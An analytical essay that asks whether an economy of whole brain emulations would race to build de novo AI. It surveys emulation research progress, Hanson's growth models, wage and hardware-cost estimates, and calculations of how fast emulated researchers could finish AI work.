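# Would an economy of brain emulations race to build de novo AI?

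## What is an emulation economy, and how could de novo AI follow it?

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Making one requires a scan, a set of cell models and a computer. The scan records the brain's cells and their connections in enough detail to distinguish individual synapses, the contacts through which one neuron acts on another. Current methods slice up preserved tissue, so the original brain does not survive. The cell models are equations that describe how each type of neuron responds to the signals it receives and how its connections change with use. The computer runs all these models at once, connected as in the scan, and links them to a real or virtual body. If the emulation is good enough, an employer could talk to it and give it work.

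Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. De novo AI is human-level or greater AI that people design or train rather than copy from a brain, and it need not resemble any brain.

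An emulation would have a person's memories, skills and moods, but it would also be a file. Whoever controlled the file could make ten thousand copies of a trained engineer, and none would need further training. Faster hardware would make the emulation think faster. If a worker became tired or unhappy, the controller could restore it from a copy saved when it felt well. The controller could also make a copy for one afternoon's task and end it when the task was done.

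With these advantages, emulations could displace human workers in most jobs. An emulation economy is one in which they do nearly all the work. A copy clan is all the copies descended from one scanned person, acting together in business or politics, and it has no close human parallel. Subjective time is time as an emulation experiences it. At 1,000 times human speed, which the economist Robin Hanson takes as typical, an emulation would experience about 83 subjective years in one calendar month. A research programme that would take a human career could fit into that month if its experiments run on computers and do not have to wait for chemistry or construction. A one-year pause to check a new system for safety would last 1,000 subjective years at that speed.

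### Two transitions

Hanson described what such a world might be like in the essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and, at greater length, in *The Age of Em* (2016). "Em" is his short word for an emulation. He guessed that emulations would be the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale, and that they would arrive within roughly a century. He used standard economics and social science to work out what would follow. In his baseline scenario, the era might last only a calendar year or two. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members accept their own deletion for the group's aims. He thought such groups might endanger human values but might also make worldwide coordination easier.

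In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two transitions. In the first, emulations take over the world's work from biological humans. In the second, the world run by emulations becomes one with superintelligent de novo AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant pages, lists Bostrom's reasons for thinking that the second transition might go better than a direct leap from humans to AI. It should be less explosive, because emulations would already be numerous and fast compared with the new AI. Control is probably easier when the gap in ability between the AI and its controllers is smaller. The group that was ahead in emulation technology might also extend its lead (the time it could pause and still finish first), and so develop AI with little interference from others.

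However, the world would have to survive two dangerous changes instead of one, and Bostrom didn't make clear which consideration outweighs the other. In his argument from the lead, he also assumes that the front-runner has no close rivals. There may be no such front-runner if many firms, copy clans and states are competing. Each would then be under pressure to cut its safety work for fear that another will finish first, which writers on AI call race dynamics.

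### How near is a human emulation?

Nobody has yet produced a complete emulation of any animal. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, argues that a viable one needs a wiring diagram, an accurate account of neural activity, some non-neuronal cells and modulating systems such as hormones, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published their wiring in 1986. Yet the best recordings of its neural activity capture about half of those neurons, for a few minutes, in worms held still, and less than a third when the worm crawls freely. Researchers have ample computing power to emulate a nervous system this small, but they lack the data to set each model neuron's properties. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies data as the main barrier for the whole field.

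The fruit fly is the most advanced case. A 2024 map of an adult female's brain covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and a group at Berkeley turned it into a running model. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from the map of its connections?", Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) separates what the group measured from what it assumed. The map supplied only which cells connect and how many synapses they share. A machine-learning system predicted whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and the group gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants, since no one can measure these cell by cell. Even so, when the group activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The group then tested the model in living flies by activating the neurons it had picked out, and some of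 its predictions held while others failed.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. It showed a virtual fly, based on this model, that walks, grooms itself, turns towards a smell and feeds. The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the new part was the link between the Berkeley model and a simulated body, and that Eon had not released the code for it. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

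A second wave of demonstrations followed the release of a map of the male fly's whole central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon had the virtual fly playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies", since most of the demonstrations he could check do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on a single music track and did not generalise to others.

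Emulating a mammal is much further off. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 of the animal's roughly 70 million neurons. For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues report a sample of similar size, less than a millionth of the brain, in which people had fully proofread 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, covering about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed. But the team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is roughly a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The run tested computers at the scale of a human brain but did not copy any particular person's brain.

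The brain "digital twins" in news stories are simulations by the definitions above, not emulations. The Transmitter, in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), described a project to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Some of that imaging tracks blood flow and oxygen, and none of it resolves single neurons. Another study fitted models to 6,986 people, and each twin consists of 90 connected regions, according to The Brighter Side of News in *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*. In a review, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues argue that a twin's fidelity to a living person depends less on computing power than on how completely and how often scientists can measure that person's brain, as The Brighter Side of News reported in *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger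 problem*.

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years, a convincing mouse in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls this schedule optimistic and allows for ten times the cost, ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. The Allen Institute also estimates a few decades in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, but the two estimates are hardly independent, since one of its scientists co-wrote the 2025 report that Schons led. Fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so a large rise in funding could move the dates. AI may help less than expected because, as Schons points out, the slow steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry and physics set their pace.

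People who have compared the two timetables nearly all expect de novo AI first, some of them within five to ten years.

The first human emulation, which Schons expects in the late 2040s, would not be enough for an emulation economy. He expects it to be generic, assembled from data on many brains, with no particular person's memories or personality. Copy clans of experienced engineers would need those memories, and they would also need to learn over months and years. An emulation with fixed connections might hold a conversation for a minute, but it could not hold a job. Long-term learning is also what researchers find hardest to measure in the brain, because the finest scans destroy the tissue and so record each synapse only once.

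### Two worlds in which emulations could still come first

The premise therefore runs against current expectations, but two quite different kinds of world would satisfy it.

In a hard-AI world, the methods of the 2020s stall short of human ability for decades, while scanning and cell modelling go on improving. Hanson's baseline is closest to this. Advances in AI since he wrote have made it harder to believe, because the stall would have to begin soon and outlast even Schons's schedule. If it did happen, the emulations would inherit a problem that human researchers had failed to solve for most of a century. A firm could spend heavily on it and have nothing to sell for many subjective years. A rival's head start would matter little when success was so far off, and skipping safety work would save only a small share of the time needed. The pressure to race would come later, once somebody had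 results that made success look close.

In a restrained world, developers know roughly how to build human-level AI, or have systems just short of it, but a law or an international agreement forbids the last step. Emulation goes ahead in the meantime, perhaps with permitted AI tracing the neurons and fitting the models. The emulation economy would therefore begin with de novo AI nearly built. Any firm or state that broke the rule could finish it quickly, perhaps in a few months of secret work. Each would know this about the others, so they would fear each other's cheating from the start.

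A restraint of this sort has to last until emulations exist, which is difficult. An agreement with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. With a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the figure is about 12 per cent. Agreements that lasted into the emulation era would tend to be sturdy, but they would have been tested only at human speed. If the chance of a breach grows with the number of decisions people take, and so with subjective time, a risk of one in a thousand per subjective year becomes a 63 per cent risk per calendar year for a society living at 1,000 times human speed. The risk may not grow this way, since inspectors could run at the same speed as the cheats and might catch them just as fast.

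If de novo AI is hard to build, when it arrives depends largely on the size and speed of the emulations' research effort. If it has instead been held back by restrictions, very little research remains, and the date depends on how well those restrictions are enforced.

### The objection from partial emulations

Emulations might also fail to come first because research on them gives AI developers what they need. Bostrom raised this worry about neuromorphic AI, which borrows methods from the brain without copying any person. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises his view, people who try to build emulations may get neuromorphic AI instead, which is probably bad.

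Wiring, cell behaviour, learning rules and hormones differ greatly in how hard they are to measure, so for years researchers will be able to reproduce only some of what a brain does. An AI developer doesn't need to reproduce a particular person, so a good account of how the cortex learns might be enough, with ordinary machine learning filling in whatever is still missing. Emulation researchers also have reason to fill in what they can't measure. Because nobody can record a whole mammalian brain cell by cell, Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn how function follows from structure in small animals, and then infer the functional details of larger brains. The more engineers infer or train rather than copy, the closer they come to building de novo AI.

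The time between a useful partial emulation and a whole one depends largely on which technical advances come first. A wiring map alone gives an AI developer little, since it doesn't show how strong each contact is or how the contact changes with learning. If scanning matures early and the learning rules are worked out last, that time might be short. The record so far also gives the objection little support. Current AI systems have architectures fundamentally different from brains, and their developers built them without a complete working model of even a worm.

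The objection is most serious in a hard-AI world, where developers lack ideas and the brain is an obvious place to look for them. If whole emulations still came first there, partial ones must have failed to supply the missing ideas, which would be some evidence that de novo AI would stay hard for a while longer. In a restrained world, the law would also have to cover brain-derived programs, including the pieces that every emulation laboratory keeps on its own machines. An emulation economy in that world would begin with the forbidden designs already in existence and a working human intelligence to study, so the second transition might need hardly any new invention.

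## How fast would an emulation economy grow?

Hanson thinks an emulation economy could double in size every month, or faster, while the world economy now takes about 15 years to double. Such growth would quickly multiply the researchers and computers available for work on de novo AI, which could bring the second transition sooner. More would also be lost with each month of delay, which would increase the temptation to rush.

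### How copying brings wages down

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) begins with an offer to cover the cost of copying an emulated contract lawyer. The copy would start without possessions or a job, and the lawyer agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living. If lawyers earn well above the cost of a new brain and body, the copy can borrow the full cost and repay it from wages. An emulation who reasons this way will keep making copies until pay in her trade falls to the lowest sum she would accept. A few such lawyers are enough to lower pay this far, because their copies can fill every post and replace lawyers who want more money.

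That lowest sum is the subsistence wage, which for an emulation just covers hardware, energy and space. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that wages would "barely cover the cost for an em to exist". A copy clan that had paid for rare training might limit its numbers so that it could charge more and recover the cost, much as a software firm charges more than the cost of a download. It could keep charging more until another clan trained a rival.

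Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, derives a similar wage floor for machine workers of any kind. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If workers multiply while factories and roads do not, each new worker adds less. If factories and roads multiply too, wages hold up only until an essential input such as land or energy stops growing. However, Barnett thinks the fall could take many years, because a larger workforce also invents more, and each invention raises what a worker can add. He gives about a one in three chance that human wages will drop below human subsistence within 20 years. The quick fall Hanson expects requires copies to multiply too fast for construction and invention to keep up.

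Copying emulations also removes a limit on growth. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) explains that today's factories can quickly make more machines but not more workers, and that a worker with 1,000 machines produces little more than one with 500. Once factories also make the workers, the labour force can grow as fast as the hardware.

Suppose a computer running an emulation earns back its purchase price in a month and a half, after electricity and upkeep, and its owner spends all the earnings on more such computers. The stock of computers then grows at a continuous rate of 1/1.5, or 67 per cent a month, and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.67, or about 1.04 months. If owners consume half the earnings, doubling takes just over two months. Subsistence wages don't stop this growth, because the rent on the hardware includes a return that its owner can reinvest. But the payback time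 has to account for everything that must grow along with the computers, including chip factories, power stations and mines. The calculation also assumes that each computer keeps earning the same amount while the copies multiply and wages fall.

### Hanson's equations

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), put the argument into a standard growth model. Output Y depends on technology and three inputs:

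Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and training. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α at 0.25, adding 1 per cent more labour adds about 0.25 per cent to output. Hanson's change to the textbook version is to let labour be the sum of human workers H and machine workers U, so that L = H + U. Output goes either to consumption C or to more capital:

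Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

A prime marks the rate at which a stock grows, and P is the price of a computer, whether it does ordinary computing or runs a machine worker.

At first computers cost too much for anyone to run a machine worker on one, so U is zero and wages rise with output per person. Eventually the computer price P falls far enough that a machine worker earns as much as the same computer would in ordinary use. Investors then keep adding machine workers, and the wage equals the rent on the hardware, P(i + p), where i is the interest rate and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. If the interest rate is steady, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

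Let g be the growth rate of output, a that of technology and h that of the human population. Before machine workers arrive,

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

and afterwards,

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Human population growth no longer appears in the second formula, and labour's exponent now multiplies the fall in computer prices. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology improving by 1 per cent a year, population growing by 1.5 per cent a year and computer prices halving every two years. Under the first formula, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles in 16 years. Under the second, it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles in 18 months. The number of machine workers would double even faster, about every ten months.

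The fast growth depends heavily on computers continuing to get cheaper. If p is zero, the second formula gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year, no faster than before. If prices halve every four years, it gives about 25 per cent, a doubling in 2.8 years. Copyable labour does little by itself in this version because the three exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input produces much less than double the output. When Hanson raises the exponents by a fifth, which brings the model closer to a world where nothing is scarce, the doubling time drops below six months.

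In one of his variations, some jobs stay exclusively human, with an exponent of 0.05, and output doubles in 27 months instead of 18. In another, technology improves with production experience, and growth becomes extremely sensitive to the human exponent. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. Because such small changes in the exponent alter the result so much, this version is poor evidence for any particular speed. In a third, machines take over jobs one type at a time. They could go from a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years if the human advantage differs by a factor of three between those points and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year.

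None of the steady growth rates Hanson works out in the paper implies a doubling every month. He bases that figure on two pieces of evidence from outside the model.

### Past eras and self-copying factories

The first is a series of past growth eras. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and now doubles about every 15 years, about 60 times as fast. Farming had replaced a foraging economy that grew much more slowly. Another 60-fold jump would cut the doubling time to three months, while a doubling every month would need a 180-fold jump.

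Three eras give only two jumps, too few to tell how large a third would be or whether one is coming. Nobody kept accounts for foragers or for most farmers, so their growth rates rest on rough guesses about population. The series doesn't show what would cause the next jump; Hanson suggests emulations. The method has had one partial test, a projection he made in 1998 from the same kind of data, which gave a median date of around 2025 for a shift to doubling every one to two years. No such shift had happened by late 2026, but this counts only slightly against the method because half the probability in any forecast lies after its median.

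Hanson's other support comes from manufacturing. In a passage from *The Age of Em* reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he estimates that factories and machine shops take roughly one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity, quality, variety and value to the ones they contain. He adds that engineers sketched designs decades ago for systems that could copy themselves almost completely in 6 to 12 months. He thinks that with further innovation the economy might double every year, month, week or even day.

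A machine shop doesn't make its own steel, electricity, chips or building, and all of these have to double as well. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of essays, counts them with the tables in which the US government records what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Write x for the list of industry outputs, A for the goods each industry uses up, D for the capital it has to replace and B for the capital it needs per unit of output. If people consume nothing and all industries grow at the same rate g, then

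x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The g that solves this equation is the fastest rate the economy can sustain. If labour is free and production methods and the use of plant stay as they are today, g is 61 per cent a year, which doubles the economy in 1.1 years. Results are broadly similar across eighteen industrial countries, apart from two with faulty data. *The Industrial Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, also estimates a doubling time of about a year for fully automated infrastructure.

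Hanson's estimate of one to three months is therefore 4 to 13 times too short for a whole economy using present methods, but it is still fair for the part that makes machines.

### What an emulation costs to run

These calculations assume that a machine worker is already cheap, but an emulation would be expensive to run on 2026 hardware. A human brain has some 170 trillion synapses, and the computer has to keep the current state of each one in fast memory. That would take between 1 and 3.5 petabytes, depending on how much detail each synapse needs and how many weak ones engineers can leave out. The H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of them. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, an hour of its work at human speed would cost $20,000 to $80,000.

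Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which gives a rough idea of the wait. A specialist might cost $200 an hour, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses $30 an hour for ordinary labour. The series also prices an eight-chip server at about $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. At that price, the hardware for one emulation would cost between $530 million and $2.1 billion. An emulation working around the clock at $30 an hour would earn about $33,000 in a month and a half.

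| Point reached | Fall in cost needed | Wait if prices halve every 2 years | Wait if they halve every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As cheap as a $200-an-hour specialist | 100 to 400 times | 13 to 17 years | 27 to 35 years |
| As cheap as a $30-an-hour worker | 670 to 2,700 times | 19 to 23 years | 38 to 46 years |
| Hardware repays its price in 1.5 months at $30 an hour | 16,000 to 65,000 times | 28 to 32 years | 56 to 64 years |

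At the faster rate, emulations would start to undercut ordinary workers between about 2045 and 2049, and the one-month doubling would become possible about nine years later. Schons expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s, close to when the undercutting would start. If scanning and cell models were ready before cheap hardware, emulations would enter the economy gradually, starting in the best-paid jobs, and growth would pick up slowly. If scanning and cell models came decades after cheap hardware, emulations could take over most work soon after the first one succeeded. Hanson told MIT IDE that the revolution, when it came, could happen within five years, which fits the second case better.

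Better software could shorten the wait. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations a second would plausibly match a human brain's performance, though his range spans four orders of magnitude. An eight-chip server provides about 30 times that. But Carlsmith's figure applies to any program that can do what a brain does, however it works. Nobody knows how far engineers could reduce the computing power an emulation needs before it stopped behaving like the person it was copied from.

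An eight-chip server draws about 12 kilowatts, so an emulation would need 15 to 60 megawatts. Even at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost $1,000 to $4,200 an hour. Chips would have to become far more energy-efficient as well as cheaper.

High speeds make this harder. In his 2012 talk, Hanson assumed that cost rises in proportion to speed, up to millions of times human speed. At 1,000 times human speed, one mind on today's hardware would draw 15 to 60 gigawatts, about the output of 15 to 60 large nuclear reactors. Brain simulations typically advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and at that speed each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so thousands of chips would have to sit very close together while giving off all that heat. In 1994 Hanson imagined a mind running 260 times faster than a human on 16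 watts, but he assumed nanomechanical computers, which would be at least 200 million times as efficient as today's hardware at the same speed.

### Energy, materials and building time

If the hardware does become cheap enough, physical production sets the pace of growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that pace by adding constraints one at a time. If every plant ran day and night with normal downtime, and labour were free, output could double in about 10 months. Paying for robots and computers to replace the workers adds less than a month. Poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels bring the doubling time to about 12 months, and delays in building and delivery bring it to 14. With a moderate share of output going to consumption, the doubling time is about 26 months.

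The small allowance for computers depends on one server replacing more than a hundred workers. An early emulation would need roughly 40,000 to 150,000 times as much computing hardware per worker. Some readers of the series expected chip production to be the bottleneck, and a reply on *The AI Industrial Explosion* was that chips are too small a share of all capital to limit growth. In an economy of early emulations, chips would make up most of the capital, so the population could grow only as fast as chip factories did.

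Energy limits growth more than metals do. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Not counting construction delays, the fastest doubling time is about 18 months with solar power and batteries at the costs expected for 2030, and about 17 months with nuclear power. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first few doublings, but mining is such a small part of the economy that overall growth would barely slow.

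The time needed to build new capital matters more as growth speeds up. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with an equation. If capital produces new capital at rate r, but each unit takes a time τ to come into use, the growth rate satisfies g = r·e^(−gτ). For the computer that pays for itself in a month and a half, the equation gives a doubling time of one month with no delay, 2.4 months with a three-month delay, and 3.5 months with a six-month delay. With the six-month delay, halving the payback time would only shorten the doubling time to 2.6 months.

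Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and on average each part of a building sits unused for about half the construction time. Emulations could plan a factory in minutes of calendar time and direct robots around the clock, but concrete would still need to set, and chip plants would need months of adjustment before most of their chips worked.

An emulation economy could grow faster even without new inventions. Without human workers, it can do without offices and driver's cabs. It can also build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because the economy would grow so much that a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of it for most of that time. Old methods that used many workers and little machinery make sense again when labour is cheap. With these changes combined, the series puts the fastest doubling time at four to eight months. An engineer who commented on the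 series reached an estimate of about five weeks by making all the machinery in his imagined workshop five times smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at small scale. Hanson's fast emulations would have small bodies for a similar reason. The miniature economy is only a rough calculation so far, but it offers a more concrete route to monthly doubling than the growth eras do.

Growth would also depend on the starting point, since machinery makes up about 1 per cent of the US economy and would have to reach 17 per cent for the fastest growth. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this shift, in which an automated sector reinvests in itself until it dominates the rest of the economy. With present methods, energy production would take about four years to double, while Hanson's whole emulation era might last only one or two years.

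Even a well-organised economy could not double every month for long if its energy use grew in proportion. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 170,000 terawatts. Thirteen doublings would bring energy use up to that level, and nearly all of the energy used would end up as heat. After a year of monthly doublings, growth could continue only if each unit of output took less and less energy, which might happen if most of what emulations bought were virtual.

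Most economists expect much slower growth from AI, a few percentage points at best. One reason is that a firm that speeds up most of its work still has to wait for the rest. Improving machines at the tasks they already do therefore achieves little, and most growth comes from giving them new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculated that American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if the machines they already used had kept improving.

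An emulation economy would almost completely satisfy that condition for human work, since an emulation with a good enough robot body could take over nearly any task. The remaining weak links would be physical, such as construction, chip-making and power. The input-output tables measure these, but they hold technology fixed, and emulations would have many subjective years to improve it. Once emulations are cheap and industry has adapted to them, a doubling time between four months and two years therefore has much better support than one month.

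If output doubled every year, the economy would only quadruple over an era of two calendar years. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 2,000 subjective years in that time, so ideas and software could change far more than the stock of factories. Forethought expects something similar for AI, with rapid software progress followed by slower industrial expansion, because it thinks building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

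## How much sooner would de novo AI arrive?

Some readers of *The Age of Em* expected de novo AI to follow the first emulations within hours, ending the era the book describes almost as soon as it began. Hanson answered them in 2016 with a calculation that gives about ten months. The result depends mostly on how much AI work is left when emulations arrive, and AI progress since 2016 has undermined his figure for the remaining work.

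### Ten more doublings

Hanson measures the work remaining before human-level AI in doublings of the economy. Output today grows mainly through innovation, so each doubling represents a certain amount of innovation across all industries. If AI research keeps the same pace relative to other fields, each doubling brings human-level AI closer by the same amount, whether it takes 15 years or a month.

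At the rates of progress he saw before 2016, Hanson expected a typical branch of AI to need two to four centuries to reach human level. Three centuries is twenty economic doublings of 15 years each. If emulations arrive when half the work is done, ten doublings remain, and an economy that doubles every month completes them in ten months. At the old pace, that work would have taken 150 years, so AI research would be moving 180 times as fast.

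Hanson thinks ten months is long enough for a whole era of history. He expects a typical emulation to experience a career of a century or more each time the economy doubles, so the ten doublings in those months would last at least ten subjective centuries. At exactly 1,000 times human speed, ten months would feel like about 830 years.

Emulation researchers could examine working brain circuits and try variations on them, which might help AI research more than other fields. Hanson doubts that this would even double AI's relative pace, because a programmer learns little from reading someone else's tangled code. If the pace did double, de novo AI would take only five doublings of the economy. But part of the economy's growth would come from building more hardware and running more emulations on it, which requires no new ideas. If that accounted for half of all growth, de novo AI would take twenty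 doublings.

| Case | Doublings left | Time at one doubling a month | Time at one doubling a year | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed, with monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's baseline | 10 | 10 months | 10 years | 830 years |
| Brain inspection doubles AI's pace | 5 | 5 months | 5 years | 420 years |
| Half of growth is only more hardware | 20 | 20 months | 20 years | 1,700 years |

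The last row may not go far enough. Hanson's case for monthly doubling relies partly on how quickly factories could copy themselves, and copying takes no invention. Let D be the number of doublings left in the baseline, f the share of growth that comes from innovation, and b the pace of AI research relative to other fields. Then

doublings needed = D / (f × b)

If D is 10, b is 1 and only a tenth of growth comes from innovation, de novo AI would take 100 doublings. At one doubling a month, that is more than eight years.

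All of this assumes that AI advances in step with innovation in general, but its recent record suggests otherwise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. At its usual growth rate, the world economy completes less than half a doubling in seven years. For part of that period, AI developers roughly tripled their staff and chips every year. AI progress therefore seems to follow the resources put into AI research much more closely than it follows the economy, and an emulation economy could put far more resources into that research.

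### A million researchers at a million times human speed

Hanson's opponents start from those resources. In the version he quotes, about a thousand researchers of average quality have worked on AI at any one time. A rich emulation economy could run a million top researchers, each 100 times as good as the average, at a million times human speed. That multiplies the research effort by

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10¹¹

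Three centuries contain about 9.5 billion seconds, so the whole job would take a tenth of a second.

Hanson makes four replies, and the most damaging is about cost. An emulation running a million times faster than a human costs at least a million times as much, so a million of them cost at least as much as a trillion emulations at human speed. Even if each ran on 20 watts, as a brain does, a trillion human-speed emulations would draw 20 terawatts, about as much as humanity uses today. On 2026 hardware, they would need 90 to 350 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

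AI research would also have to share the hardware with everything else. If it got 1 per cent, the economy would have to support the equivalent of 100 trillion people, roughly 12,000 times the present human population. Starting from a workforce the size of today's population, that takes between 13 and 14 doublings. Hanson expects de novo AI after ten, so by his estimate ordinary research would produce it before the economy was large enough to support this project.

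His reply about quality matters less. Some researchers publish 100 times as many papers as others, but part of the difference is luck, and a young copy of a star who enters a different field might do no better than its colleagues there. Leaving out the factor of 100 raises the estimate from a tenth of a second to about ten seconds.

Hanson also points out that the same money could speed up any other field that doesn't have to wait for physical processes, so AI would not get far ahead of the others. This affects how much else would change before de novo AI arrived, but it is no reason to expect AI to take many calendar years. The reply is also weaker if construction and chip-making limit the economy to doubling once a year, since AI research would then be one of the few fields that could advance faster.

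Finally, Hanson argues that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. Where people have measured it, he writes, research progress rises roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. The square root of 10¹¹ is about 316,000, and three centuries divided by that is a little over eight hours. Diminishing returns alone would therefore still give the few hours that his critics expected, so his answer depends mostly on the cost of the hardware.

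A better test is a research programme that an early emulation economy could sustain. Suppose the economy supports the equivalent of a billion human workers and assigns 1 per cent of them to AI research. That is equivalent to 10,000 researchers working at 1,000 times human speed, or 10,000 times the effort of the thousand humans in the quoted argument. The remaining 150 years of work would take five and a half days if progress rose in proportion to effort, or 18 months if it rose with the square root of effort.

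But speeding researchers up is different from adding more of them, because ten researchers working side by side may all try the same idea, while one researcher working ten times as fast sees the result of each attempt before starting the next. If everything in a field ran 1,000 times faster, including its computers, progress would be 1,000 times faster too. Applying the square root only to the tenfold rise in the number of researchers gives a speed-up of about 3,200 times, so the work would take 17 days.

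A thousand human researchers is also too low a figure for the 2020s. If the field starts with 100,000, the emulation programme has only a tenth as many people, and the last method gives just under six months. Applying the square root to everything gives 15 years. The same programme therefore takes anywhere from days to more than a decade, depending on whether thinking faster helps as much as it seems to and on how large the field already was.

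### What the square root measures

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson supported his claim about weak returns with a study of crop yields and government spending on farm research. Scott Alexander objected in *Book Review* that this study is weak evidence about AI, and that private research usually has a much larger effect than public research. McCluskey (2016), in *AGI Timelines*, noted that Hanson also cites a paper on total research spending in 30 countries. That paper found that research raises innovation, but not enough to sustain growth by itself. McCluskey thought such papers did little to help judge Hanson's bolder forecast that AI progress would slow relative to the economy.

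Hanson also argues more broadly that if innovation rose in proportion to the number of researchers, the world would be passing up enormous gains by employing so few. Countries that spend more on research should then also grow much faster, and they don't clearly do so. But a country that does little research can use discoveries made elsewhere, so comparing countries would hide much of the benefit even if returns were high.

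Cunningham and colleagues have figures for AI itself. They build on a standard model of innovation, which for AI can be written as

A′ = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, and A′ is the rate at which it improves. R is research effort, which combines researchers with the computers they use, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to current effort, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Hanson's square root corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

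Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the return to research. When progress is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They put both growth rates at threefold a year, so the ratio is about 1. This is consistent with Hanson, since λ and β could both be 0.5. Doubling effort would then speed up progress by only 41 per cent at first, but keeping it doubled would eventually make efficiency about twice as high as it would otherwise have been.

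The ratio is uncertain because its inputs are uncertain. The paper lists other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, ranging from 1.5 to 10 times. If effort tripled each year, these would imply returns between 0.4 and 2.1. The growth of effort is also partly a guess, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide their research spending.

All these figures come from a world in which research effort grew severalfold each year, and nobody knows whether the same exponents would hold if it grew a millionfold. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that they probably wouldn't. With today's tools, for example, no number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find a change, make it and test it, usually several times. He argues that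 a field can use only a limited number of researchers at any moment, and that only better tools for dividing up the work will raise that limit.

Trammell wrote about AI systems doing AI research, but much of his argument also applies to emulations. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary steady growth, adding researchers may raise the rate of progress once but not keep raising it.

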